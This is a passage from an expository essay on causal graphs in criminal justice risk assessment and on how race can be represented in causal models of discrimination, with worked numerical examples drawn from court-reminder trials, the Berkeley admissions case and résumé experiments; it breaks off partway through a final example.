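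Regression can also overlook a cause that almost everyone in the data shares. Prins and Reich (2018), in *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?*, distinguish the causes of crime from the causes of individual differences in crime. If nearly everyone who passes through the courts is poor, knowing that someone is poor won't help predict whether the police will arrest them again, but poverty could still be a major reason why these people are in court.

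Finally, a variable can earn a large weight because it shares a cause with the outcome. Barabas and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Prins and Reich, the only place in their paper where they rely on a causal graph:

```
intensive policing → resentment of police
intensive policing → re-arrest
```

Resentment of the police is an example of what developers of risk tools call antisocial cognition. In this graph, resentment has no effect on re-arrest, and intensive policing is a confounder that causes both.

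In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a previous arrest, 500 live under intensive policing. Of those 500, 80% resent the police and 50% are re-arrested. Of the other 500, 20% resent the police and 20% are re-arrested.

| | People | Re-arrested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive policing, resentful | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Intensive policing, not resentful | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Elsewhere, resentful | 100 | 20 | 20% |
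| Elsewhere, not resentful | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Among the 500 resentful people, 220 (44%) are re-arrested, compared with 130 (26%) of the other 500. A tool that gave resentful people higher scores would predict better than one that ignored resentment. But an official who took the 18-point difference for an effect would expect a programme that ended all resentment to lower the overall rate from 35% to 26%. In fact the rate would not move:

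P(re-arrest | do(no resentment)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%

Reducing policing to the level elsewhere would lower the re-arrest rate to 20%, so 150 fewer people would be re-arrested. The share of people who resent the police would also fall from 50% to 20%.

A regression that included policing would give resentment no weight here, but this remedy becomes less reliable as intensive policing becomes more common. When half the people in the data live under intensive policing, it accounts for about 10% of the variation in re-arrest, and cutting it back would prevent 150 re-arrests per 1,000 people. If 95% lived under it, it would account for less than 2% of the variation, but cutting it back would prevent 285 re-arrests per 1,000. If everyone lived under it, no regression on those data could detect its effect.

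Many specialists in offender treatment would add an arrow from resentment to re-arrest. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* (2026), a review of research on the personalities of prisoners, calls criminogenic thinking a priority target for correctional programmes because it is associated with reoffending and therapy can change it. Resentment in the example could meet both conditions, yet changing it would not lower the risk of re-arrest. The arrow is plausible, though, since someone who resents the police may be more likely to argue with an officer and get arrested. A trial of the therapy would be better evidence than the association or the graph.

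Prins later studied how the justice system affects attitudes, using surveys that followed 500 boys from Pittsburgh public schools from age 7 to 28. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, reports that antisocial attitudes, antisocial behaviour and the number of antisocial friends increased after each arrest or conviction. Prins adjusted for school performance, mental health, parents' convictions and neighbourhood, among other factors. The result supports an arrow from the justice system to attitudes, but it doesn't rule out one from attitudes to arrest.

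### From patterns to experiments

Barabas and colleagues propose still using machine learning, but to find features that strongly predict reoffending and treat them as hypotheses about what to change and when. Researchers would then test these hypotheses, ideally in a randomised experiment. Where that is impossible or unethical, they would compare similar people who did and did not receive the intervention.

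Apart from the policing example, the paper uses potential outcomes instead of graphs. For instance, an experiment on therapy for prisoners can compare the effects of different start times or numbers of hours, which a risk score can't measure.

Regulators will not approve a new drug without trials, but the authors cite a survey which found that only 16% of evaluated interventions in the US criminal justice system had undergone a randomised experiment. They acknowledge that prisons may lack the resources for experiments, and that assigning vulnerable people to a control group raises ethical concerns.

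Their proposal is weak at generating hypotheses because machine learning, like regression, would miss a cause that almost everyone shares. Applied to the invented policing data, it would point to resentment if, as seems likely, the records described only individuals. A trial would then produce the useful finding that reducing resentment does not reduce re-arrest, but nobody would learn anything about policing. An analyst who drew the graph first would have a reason to test a change in policing even though no variable in the file pointed to it.

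### Trials of court reminders

Barabas and colleagues argue that a court deciding on pretrial release can change the risk it is trying to forecast, because it can choose the conditions of release. For example, it can send text message reminders of court dates, which are cheap. The decision would look like a pure forecasting problem if the judge could only detain or release.

In a New York trial in 2016 and 2017, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah studied 20,234 people due to attend summons hearings. Without text messages, 37.9% failed to appear. The messages lowered that rate by 9.9 percentage points, or about a quarter.

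*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports less consistent results from other trials. One with 30,870 defendants found a reduction of 8.2 points. Two found reductions of 2 and 6 points that were not statistically significant, and a small one found a 1.8-point increase in warrants that could easily have been chance.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore ran their own trial with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. They randomly assigned 2,898 clients to receive text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date, and 2,811 to receive none. The messages were in English, Spanish or Vietnamese.

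| | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant at first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Arrest warrant at any court date | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed because of a missed date | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Reminders thus cut warrants at the first court date by about a fifth and jailings by a similar proportion. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in jailings runs from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, so the benefit could be quite small. But some clients in the control group began receiving reminders partway through the study, which probably makes the longer-term estimates too low. Reminders cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, so sending them to 1,000 people with one case each would cost about $600 and keep about 14 of them out of jail.

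In the same trial, one predictor of warrants may not have been a cause. The messages asked clients to reply if they planned to attend. Only 2.9% of those who confirmed got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who did not. That difference is almost 14 percentage points, while the whole reminder programme lowered the rate by about 2.5. People who already planned to attend were probably more likely to reply, so getting everyone to reply might achieve very little. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore left confirmations out of their analysis of the programme's effect.

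This trial does not show whether reminders reduce racial disparities, because it reports separate effects for felony and misdemeanour cases but not for racial groups. Suppose that 15% of one group and 10% of another get warrants. If reminders cut both rates by a fifth, to 12% and 8%, the gap would narrow from 5 points to 4. But if half of the first group had no working phone, its rate would fall only to 13.5% and the gap would widen to 5.5 points. About a third of the county's clients had no cellphone number on file. Black and Hispanic clients made up a slightly larger share of clients with a number than of all clients, so missing numbers were not concentrated among them.

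A missed hearing leads to jail only after several further steps, and each offers another place to intervene:

```
missed hearing → warrant → police encounter → jail
```

Judges can decline to issue a warrant, and can release people who return to court on one. Of the Santa Clara clients who received warrants between 2019 and 2021, only half went to jail within two years of the missed court date. Most people with an open warrant are arrested during an unrelated encounter such as a traffic stop. If the police stop one group more often, its members will be jailed more often for the same number of missed hearings. A reminder will not change that, nor will it provide childcare or time off work.

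### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions do call mainly for a prediction. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the difference formally. Let Y(0) be 1 if a person would miss court without an intervention, and Y(1) be 1 if they would miss it even with the intervention. X stands for what the court knows about them. Officials can rank people by their risk without help or by how much the intervention would reduce that risk:

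Risk: E[Y(0) | X]

Benefit: E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

If the intervention is jail, and jail guarantees attendance, then Y(1) is 0 for everyone and the two formulas are identical. The judge then needs only a prediction of Y(0) to estimate how much detention would improve attendance. That estimate doesn't settle whether the improvement justifies jailing someone.

When an intervention works better for some people than for others, ranking people by risk can give a different order from ranking them by how much the intervention would help. Suppose free transport would lower the rate of missed hearings from 60% to 55% in one group, whose members mostly miss hearings for reasons other than transport, and from 30% to 10% in another. Ranking by risk puts the first group ahead, but 100 free rides would prevent 5 missed hearings in that group and 20 in the second.

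Liu and colleagues point out that many tools in use estimate neither quantity. Developers fit them to records in which some people received help and others did not, so the score depends on how much help was available at the time. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson, who use the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overstate risk because they ignore later reforms. A tool built before a county introduced reminders could make this error.

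There are also good reasons to rank by risk. People may believe that the neediest should come first even when someone else would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a possible aim, but want institutions to state it openly and work out how much benefit is lost as a result. Supporters of risk-need-responsivity argue instead that higher-risk people benefit more. *Treatment of individuals incarcerated for sexual offenses in the German prison system* (2025) summarises this view and adds that too much treatment can be counterproductive for low-risk people. If that is right, risk is a usable stand-in for benefit, but this is a claim about effects and has to be checked for each programme.

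Supervised release, for example, consists of electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Closer surveillance can leave people worse off by catching more violations of their release conditions. Courts may use the same risk score to assign people to either programme, although there is little reason to expect the same people to benefit from both.

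Evidence from education suggests that predictions can be useful when they lead to effective help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 points. But an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak or no effects. Estimating the benefits of help doesn't guarantee success either. In an earlier trial in employment services, some caseworkers received software that recommended the programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker, but they mostly ignored it.

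These examples weaken the claim by Barabas and colleagues that machine learning should not be used for prediction at all, but not their argument against choosing treatments by regression weight. Researchers can also treat a risk score itself as an intervention, and have tested one by giving it to judges in some cases and withholding it in others.

### Whose behaviour to change

Looking for interventions does not by itself widen the range of questions very much. An agency could run excellent trials of therapy for defendants and never examine its own conduct. In *Studying up* (2020), Barabas and a partly different set of co-authors argued that researchers should study people with power in the court system. The title comes from a debate in anthropology about studying the powerful as well as the poor.

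*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a risk tool for judges, built as a demonstration. The tool predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, rather than a defendant's "failure to appear", as ordinary tools do. The developers defined failure to adhere as a bail decision that keeps someone in jail for more than 48 hours. They combined court records with facts about the judges, such as age, marital status and education. Given one decision that led to such a detention and one that did not, the model rates the first as riskier 79% of the time. The developers report an equivalent figure of 66% for the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool, although the two tools predict different things.

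The researchers had planned to study trends in judges' bail decisions, but the state paused the study after deciding that using its own data to ask about judges was too politically risky. Any method that depends on official records can face this obstacle, because the agency whose conduct is in question may control the data.

A tool that scores judges has the same limitation as one that scores defendants, because predicting which judges will set unaffordable bail doesn't tell us what would make them stop. The predictions can still prompt others to act. Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), who developed the idea of predicting unjust treatment by the system, suggest that these predictions could help defence lawyers prepare or alert judges to cases that need review.

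An experiment can also target judges directly. The William T. Grant Foundation describes a Texas study of public report cards that would show how many people each judge detains, the average cash bail the judge sets and the racial gaps in both. The aim is to reduce racial disparities among defendants under 25. The study follows the method of Barabas and colleagues, but it tries to change the behaviour of officials. *From risky individuals to risky systems* (2025) similarly proposes widening the risk-need-responsivity model in forensic mental health to include institutions and social structures.

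### Arrests are not offences

Barabas and colleagues write of finding the "drivers of crime", but the data available to courts mostly record arrests and convictions. In their policing example, intensive policing could raise arrests without affecting crime. Suppose that 60% of people in each area commit a new offence, and that the police arrest five-sixths of them in the intensively policed area and one-third in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 50% and 20%, the same as before.

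The same figures could also arise if offending were more common in the intensively policed area and the police had gone there for that reason. Reducing patrols might then lead to more crime even as arrests fell. The graph has no variable for offending. To distinguish these cases, an analyst would have to add one and find a way to measure it.

Self-reports are one way to measure later offending without depending on whom the police choose to arrest. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime* compared 31 people first convicted between the ages of 19 and 26 with 239 who had no convictions by then. The convicted group reported more offending between 27 and 32, even after adjustment for offending reported at 15 to 18. This is some evidence that a conviction can lead to more crime. But the sample is small, and people whose offending increased in their early twenties would have been more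 likely both to be convicted and to keep offending.

The Santa Clara trial avoids much of this difficulty because it measures warrants and jail, which harm defendants whatever they have done, and does not use them to estimate crime. A researcher studying reoffending has to decide whether the aim is to reduce offences, arrests or both, because a change in policing can move them in opposite directions.

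## Deciding how to represent race in the graph

In graphs of racial inequality, race is often at the top with arrows leading out of it, as in the college admissions graph of Nilforoshan and colleagues. An arrow from race to admission means that changing an applicant's race could change the decision. But nobody can assign a race to someone the way a court assigns reminders, and researchers disagree about whether changing a person's race even makes sense as a concept.

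### Whether race can be a cause

The older objection rests on a rule from the statistician Paul Holland, who in 1986 limited causes to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments" (quoted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*). A drug qualifies because a doctor can give it or withhold it, but an experimenter cannot give someone a different race, so under this rule race has no effects to estimate.

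Judea Pearl and, separately, Clark and Madelyn Glymour reject the rule. Pearl's do-operator works on a model, so an analyst can apply it to race whether or not anyone could change a person's race in practice. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) compares race with smoking. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what such an experiment would involve.

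That answers a purely practical objection. But Weinberger adds that race must be able to vary without everything else about a person varying too. Otherwise, "race caused the rejection" would only mean "employers reject people like this", because no comparison could distinguish the two claims.

A researcher also has to choose which experiment to imagine. It could change an applicant's appearance, an employer's beliefs about the applicant, or the society they both live in, and each change would have different effects. Weinberger discusses a fictional case in which someone alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if this change made sense, it would be the wrong test of whether an employer discriminated last week, since the person would have lived a different life and might never have applied for the job.

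Kohler-Hausmann (2018), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the real difficulty is what race is, which the debate over manipulation has missed. Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, later developed this objection with the philosopher Lily Hu.

### The Berkeley admissions graph

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain the objection with a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The example is about sex, but they intend the argument to cover race too. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, the gap disappeared, and women sometimes did slightly better than men. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

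Pearl draws the case like this:

```
sex → department → admission
sex → admission
```

He takes the direct arrow from sex to admission to represent intentional discrimination. The route through department is an indirect effect.

Two invented departments can reproduce the overall figures. One admits 50% of its applicants and the other 30%, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to the 50% department | 700 | 250 |
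| Admitted there | 350 | 125 |
| Applied to the 30% department | 300 | 750 |
| Admitted there | 90 | 225 |
| Admitted overall | 440 (44%) | 350 (35%) |

To find the direct effect, the analyst keeps each woman's choice of department and changes only the sex on her application. Nothing happens to admissions, so the direct effect is zero. To find the indirect effect, the analyst leaves the sex on the form alone and gives women the men's pattern of applications:

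0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

The women's admission rate rises from 35% to 44%, so the choice of department accounts for the whole gap. Anyone who equates discrimination with the direct effect would conclude that this university does not discriminate.

Both calculations rely on modularity. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the graph stands for two equations:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

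Giving women the men's applications replaces the upper equation and, by modularity, leaves the lower one unchanged. The departments still admit 50% and 30%, and admissions committees respond to a woman's application as before.

Modularity can fail simply because the graph omits a variable. The two departments have 475 and 315 places. If women applied to them in the same proportions as men, the larger one would have 1,400 applicants and could admit only 34% of them, and both sexes would have an overall admission rate of 39.5%. An analyst can fix this by adding the number of places to the graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are concerned with a failure that no added variable would fix.

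### When an effect is part of the category

A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. A constitutive relation has no such order, because it holds between a thing and whatever makes it that thing. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule but don't cause it. If a hydrogen atom is removed, the molecule is no longer water, so it would be odd to ask how the water behaves without that atom.

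Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the distinction to religion. An analyst might draw "Catholic" as a cause of believing in the Resurrection, attending Mass on Sundays and accepting that the Pope is infallible, then hold these fixed to find the direct effect of being Catholic. It is hard to say what would produce that effect. One person can skip Mass and still be Catholic, but if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion. In a modular graph, it would stay the same and keep all its other effects.

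They think sex and race work this way. Part of being a woman in a given society is being expected to study some subjects and not others. In the Berkeley case, they write, "math is a male-y thing". If women applied to maths departments as often as men did, being a woman would mean something different, and committees might respond to it differently. The analyst's calculation assumes that committees would respond in the same way.

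Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of attached earlobes to answer the objection that sex is just a bodily trait and everything else is a consequence of it. A committee member who rejects applicants with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and maybe unkind. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex already affects how people treat one another in many other parts of life. The graph represents those other parts as indirect effects. If they make the direct effect discriminatory, an analyst who removes them also removes the reason for caring about the direct effect.

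Hu makes a related point in the online essay *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), about an experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under names such as Greg and Jamal. Nobody runs the same experiment with Katie and Claire. A gap in employers' responses to those names would be strange, but it would not reflect a history of racial inequality.

The earlobe argument explains well why discrimination matters, but it is less convincing as a reason to treat a history of exclusion as part of what a woman is. That history could make a bias against women more serious without being part of the category, just as a town's earlier floods can make the next one more serious without being part of it. In that case, an analyst could still estimate the bias by itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that a full defence of their view of social categories would need a separate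 work.

The estimated direct effect of race also depends on which variables the analyst represents separately from race. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), another essay by Hu, gives an example about wages. Suppose that being Black lowers a worker's pay by $5 an hour, and that $3 of this arises because Black workers end up in lower-paid parts of the labour market. The direct effect is $2 in a graph with a separate variable for position in the labour market and $5 in a graph without one. Two analysts could therefore agree about every cause and still report different amounts of discrimination. Each figure correctly measures a precisely defined effect, but someone has to decide which effect counts as discrimination, and wage data won't help with that decision.

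### What a constitutive diagram can do

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose constitutive diagrams, which show the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category. A diagram for sex might include who applies to which departments, which careers people consider suitable for women and how strongly they associate maths with men. People could then argue about which of these a decision-maker may act on, and ask how the meaning of the category would change if one of them changed.

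An analyst could use such a diagram as a warning. If it shows department choice as part of sex, it is a mistake to split the Berkeley gap into a part due to sex and a part due to department. But the analyst could not calculate an admission rate from it, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no equations for these diagrams, no counterpart to the do-operator and no way to estimate anything from data. They hold that a change in who studies maths would change what it means to be a woman, but a university could not use a constitutive diagram to predict whether its committees would then admit more women or fewer.

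They also don't say how to tell a constituent of race from an effect of race, and everything else depends on that decision. They accept that people would still need a moral theory to say which practices are wrong.

### Which version of a person to compare

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the criticism to individual cases. Their example is the claim that a lender would have approved Nora, a Latina mortgage applicant, if she had not been Latina. They say that judging this claim requires a theory of race, and they consider three.

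One can imagine changing someone's race if races are biological kinds, but that theory is scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If societies created races, as social constructivists believe, the concept is useful for fighting injustice, but Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it supports counterfactuals for other purposes. Counterfactual fairness therefore seems to need the biological theory.

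This argument is too quick, because a constructivist can say that a different ancestry, appearance and social position would put someone in another racial category. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything except race the same, although Kusner and colleagues' definition requires recalculating whatever race affects.

Their other worry is more serious. Many versions of a person would count as belonging to another race, and the analyst has to choose one. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) shows how much can depend on the choice. Jamal is Black and has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could be any of these pupils:

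- Someone at the same school with the same 3.7.
- Someone at the same school with 3.9, which corrects for that school's racial gap in grades.
- Someone at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82, which corrects for the national gap.

If an employer calls back everyone with at least 3.8, Jamal and the pupil with 3.7 both miss out, so comparing them shows no discrimination. But compared with either of the others, Jamal has lost a job interview because of his race. Even after marking some causal paths as unfair, the analyst must still decide whether to correct by the school's gap or the country's.

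Kasirzadeh and Smart would still allow counterfactuals, but they ask modellers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what their chosen comparison leaves out. These statements would at least show that two analysts had compared Jamal with different people.

### What the race column records

An analyst who avoids counterfactuals still has to know what a column labelled "race" contains. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of the ProPublica reporters how Broward County had assigned defendants to racial categories in the COMPAS data, and he did not know. Police records elsewhere may contain the race a person reported, the race another agency had on file or an officer's own judgement, and the race recorded for one person can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

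Hanna and colleagues advise matching the measure of race to the outcome being studied. The race an officer perceives at first glance suits a study of police stops, while the race an employer infers from an accent or surname suits a study of workplace discrimination. For voting, a person's self-identified race is more relevant. These measures can differ for the same person, so a single race column may understate a disparity that another measure would show.

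Recorded race can also depend on outcomes. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Saperstein and Penner suggesting that people who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to report a darker racial identity in surveys. A graph would show this as an arrow from unemployment to recorded race, the reverse of the arrow most analysts draw. If the survey came after the job loss, part of the measured racial gap in unemployment would come from job loss changing how people reported their race.

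They recommend studying the effects of racism instead of the effects of race. Reporting that race raises the rate of an illness may encourage readers to look for something wrong with the patients, whereas measuring residential segregation, or how a hospital treats people, identifies something a government could change. In policing, analysts can see problems with the data without estimating an effect of race. Hanna and colleagues point to a survey of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

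### Perceived race and signals of race

Many researchers leave a person's race alone and vary what a decision-maker believes about it. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate it with a prosecutor who reads a case file. The average effect of perceived race is

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges, b and w mean that the prosecutor believes the arrested person to be Black or white, and x is everything else in the file.

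The résumé experiment has this form. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to Weinberger, they chose the names using birth certificates and a survey. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because survey respondents did not perceive them that way.

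Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, apply this approach to algorithms. They argue that the analyst must specify both the cue and the moment when the decision-maker perceives it. Changing a postcode, for instance, could give a different result from changing a name. The timing matters because it determines which variables are mediators. If interviewers mark women down and the company then hires strictly by interview score, the score is a mediator, and an analyst who adjusts for it will find no discrimination. Treating the start of the interview as the moment of perception avoids this error.

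The analyst may adjust only for facts fixed before the decision-maker perceived the person's race or sex, and fewer facts are fixed early in a process than late in it. Starting the analysis later therefore makes it easier to find comparable people, but the estimate then excludes any earlier discrimination.

In their 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what a prosecutor perceives when perceiving race. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. If such beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who holds them fixed removes part of the effect under study. A researcher might do this deliberately, reasoning that a prosecutor may properly consider a criminal record. But that is a moral judgment about what counts as discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to acknowledge and defend it as one. They do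 not oppose experiments on discrimination.

Weinberger does not want to replace race with the perception of race either. An applicant may lack certain qualifications because of earlier discrimination, which the employer's perception cannot explain, so a graph of hiring still needs race. Weinberger proposes that experiments manipulate signals of race. The résumé experiment changes the applicant's name to one they would plausibly have had if they belonged to another race, which shows how race affects the employer's decision through that signal.

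Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test whether authenticity raises its price, but a dealer could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offered. This experiment works because labels are usually accurate outside it. Similarly, an experiment that uses names to signal race depends on names being a fairly reliable guide to race in ordinary life.

Researchers can sometimes study a signal without changing it themselves. Grogger and Ridgeway compared police stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark before stopping the car. A larger racial disparity by day would then be evidence that officers take race into account.

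Weinberger concedes much to the critics. The method needs a limited set of signals that the experimenter can vary separately, which a written application may provide and a face-to-face meeting may not. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's lines and copied her gestures, while a woman did the same for Donald Trump. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original and wondered why he was smiling so much.

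That might mean viewers had no bias against Clinton as a woman, or that they read a smile differently on a man. A better version of the play would change the smile too, but there would be just as much reason to change the posture, the tone of voice and the jokes. With no clear place to stop, the experiment only compares how people treat male and female politicians in general. Weinberger accepts that claims about discrimination have no clear causal meaning in such cases, and that manipulating signals cannot separate race from class.

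### Race as a summary of other traits

The most ambitious reply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann is to accept that names, schools and jobs may be part of race and still treat race as a cause. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) do this with two linked models that describe the same situation at different levels of detail. They object that Weinberger's approach works only if such features are signals of race and not parts of it, so it depends on rejecting the view that created the problem.

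Their introductory example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model has a variable for the exact shade, with values such as crimson, scarlet, turquoise and cyan. A simpler model has only red and blue. A rule called an alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and turquoise and cyan to blue.

An object can't change from red to blue and keep the same shade, so a single graph containing both color and shade would violate modularity. Separate models of color and shade each satisfy it. The color model is a sound summary of the shade model if changing crimson to cyan in the shade model, then translating the result into colors, gives the same answer as changing red to blue in the color model. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency.

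For race, the detailed model contains ancestry, appearance, name, education, work history and whatever else a theory of race includes. The simpler model contains race and the outcome. Changing a person's race means changing enough details that the person falls into another category under the alignment between the two models. Because race is a summary of these details, one cannot change it while holding all of them fixed.

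Consistency is a demanding requirement. Suppose that changing Greg to Jamal on a résumé lowers the chance of a callback by 5 percentage points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 1 point. Either change could make the applicant more likely to be Black than white. The effect of race is then 5 points, 1 point, or an average that depends on how the analyst weights the two changes. If every such change lowered the chance by about 3 points, we could reasonably speak of a single effect of race.

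Mossé and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether any plausible alignment is even roughly consistent across settings, which they regard as largely an empirical question. They also admit that someone must choose which comparison matters, as in a US Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man. He lost his job because of his sex if he is compared with a woman who is attracted to men, but not if he is compared with a woman who is attracted to women, since the employer would have fired her too. The judges disagreed about which comparison to make, and abstraction provides a way to write down either one.

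Their method lets an analyst still claim that sex can have effects, but it doesn't justify the Berkeley calculation. If the choice of department is part of sex, it belongs in the detailed model, and the analyst can't also treat it as a separate variable in the simpler model to divide up the nine-point gap.

Mossé and colleagues give constitutive questions a causal form. Oona's parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult, which moves her from one category to another. We can also ask whether they would let her watch it if childhood came with different norms, which changes the alignment between the category and its norms. The second question has a definite answer in principle, and Mossé and colleagues think some claims of racial discrimination have the same form. To estimate the answer, though, a researcher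 would need evidence about how people behave under different norms.

The philosopher Alex Tolbert is more cautious. Mossé and colleagues describe Tolbert as agnostic about whether race is a cause, and report two of Tolbert's reasons. First, estimating an effect of race requires comparable people of each race, and some parts of the population may lack them because race and socio-economic status are so closely connected, and perhaps partly the same thing. Second, Tolbert doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough for racial categories to explain much. Unlike Holland's rule, agnosticism leaves open the possibility that race is a cause.

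### Four ways to draw the graph

A modeller has at least four options, and each is suited to a different question.

| Race in the graph | A question it can answer | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A cause of schooling, income and decisions | How much of a gap runs through each route, if the routes are separable? | An answer that holds wherever one draws the line between race and its effects |
| A perceived cue, such as a name | Would this employer have called if the name had suggested another race? | Earlier discrimination, and the effects of other cues |
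| One component, such as neighbourhood | What would happen if a family lived somewhere else? | Any conclusion about race as a whole |
| A grouping outside the graph | How much would a class or a reminder help each group? | An explanation of why the groups differ |

Treating race as a cause is the strongest claim and needs the most assumptions. The analyst has to defend modularity for every path and decide whether race and the outcome have common causes. In return, the graph shows the possible sources of a gap together. An error in dividing up the paths matters less if the analyst treats them as suggestions about where to look than it would in a court case over the size of a direct effect.

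If the graph represents race as a cue, a researcher can run an experiment, and the findings are hard to dismiss. However, the findings apply to only one decision at a time.

Studying one component of race follows a suggestion by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who in 2016 described race as a "bundle of sticks", only some of which a researcher can change. Weinberger objects that they do not explain which components make up race or how those components are related. This is a problem for measuring racial discrimination, but a city considering whether to help families move to other neighbourhoods can mostly ignore it, because the effect of moving on their income is useful to know whether or not neighbourhood is part of race.

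If the analyst treats race as a grouping, they draw a graph such as course → skill → hired, with no arrow out of race, and let the size of each effect differ between groups. Bynum and colleagues treat social categories this way, as partitions of the population, when they allocate a limited intervention. The choice of categories still matters. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Howell and Emerson that compared five ways of measuring race and found that each led to a different conclusion about inequality.

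One project can use several of these. A city might send out résumés to test whether local employers discriminate by race, find that they do, and separately run a trial of a training course in each racial group. The graph for the trial would not need an arrow from race to hiring, even though employers respond to race.

### How far the objection reaches

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest against attempts to divide a disparity into the effect of race and the effects of other things. It is weaker against estimates of how a programme affects each group.

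Suppose a school district offers an evening maths class and decides by lottery who attends. The class raises the exam pass rate from 40% to 55% in one racial group and from 60% to 65% in another, so giving everyone the class would narrow the gap from 20 percentage points to 10. The lottery assigns only attendance, so these estimates do not depend on whether race is a bodily trait, a social position or a summary of many traits.

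Much the same is true without a lottery. To estimate the effect of the class within one racial group, an analyst might compare pupils with similar family incomes who did and didn't attend. Income may well be part of what race is, but the analyst doesn't have to separate the two, because everyone in the comparison belongs to the same racial group. The analyst still has to account for ordinary confounders, such as how much each pupil likes maths.

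The objection applies again if the analyst tries to explain why one group gains 15 points and the other 5. Pupils in the group that gains more may have had worse teaching beforehand. The figures do not show that a pupil who gained a lot would have gained less as a member of the other group, because that is a claim about changing the pupil's race.

It also returns when a programme becomes large. Phenomenal World's essay on direct effects asks why race should affect police killings in the same way in a world where Black and white people had equal incomes. Mossé and colleagues similarly allow that what counts as part of race can depend on how common certain traits are. They think researchers may be able to ignore this in a small experiment but not in a sweeping policy change. A maths class for 200 girls is unlikely to change which subjects people think of as male, but a national programme might.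 Admissions committees could then start to treat all women differently, including those who never took the class, and a trial with 200 girls could not have measured that effect.

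## Drawing common causes and the way people enter the data

An analyst who puts race in a graph has to decide whether any arrow should point into it. Most graphs in research on fair algorithms have no such arrow, which amounts to assuming that nothing confounds race. Mitchell and colleagues include one in their hiring graph:

```
history → race
history → family status at birth
race → education → hiring
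race → hiring
family status at birth → education
family status at birth → hiring
```

"Family status" is short for socio-economic status, and "history" covers events such as slavery and segregation. A baby's race and its parents' poverty are correlated in the data because of the back-door path through history, not because the baby's race makes its parents poor.

### Two sizes for one gap

Invented figures for 1,000 applicants of each race show how much can depend on that path.

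| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Born into poorer families | 700 | 300 |
| Hired from that group | 140 (20%) | 90 (30%) |
| Born into better-off families | 300 | 700 |
| Hired from that group | 150 (50%) | 420 (60%) |
| Hired overall | 290 (29%) | 510 (51%) |

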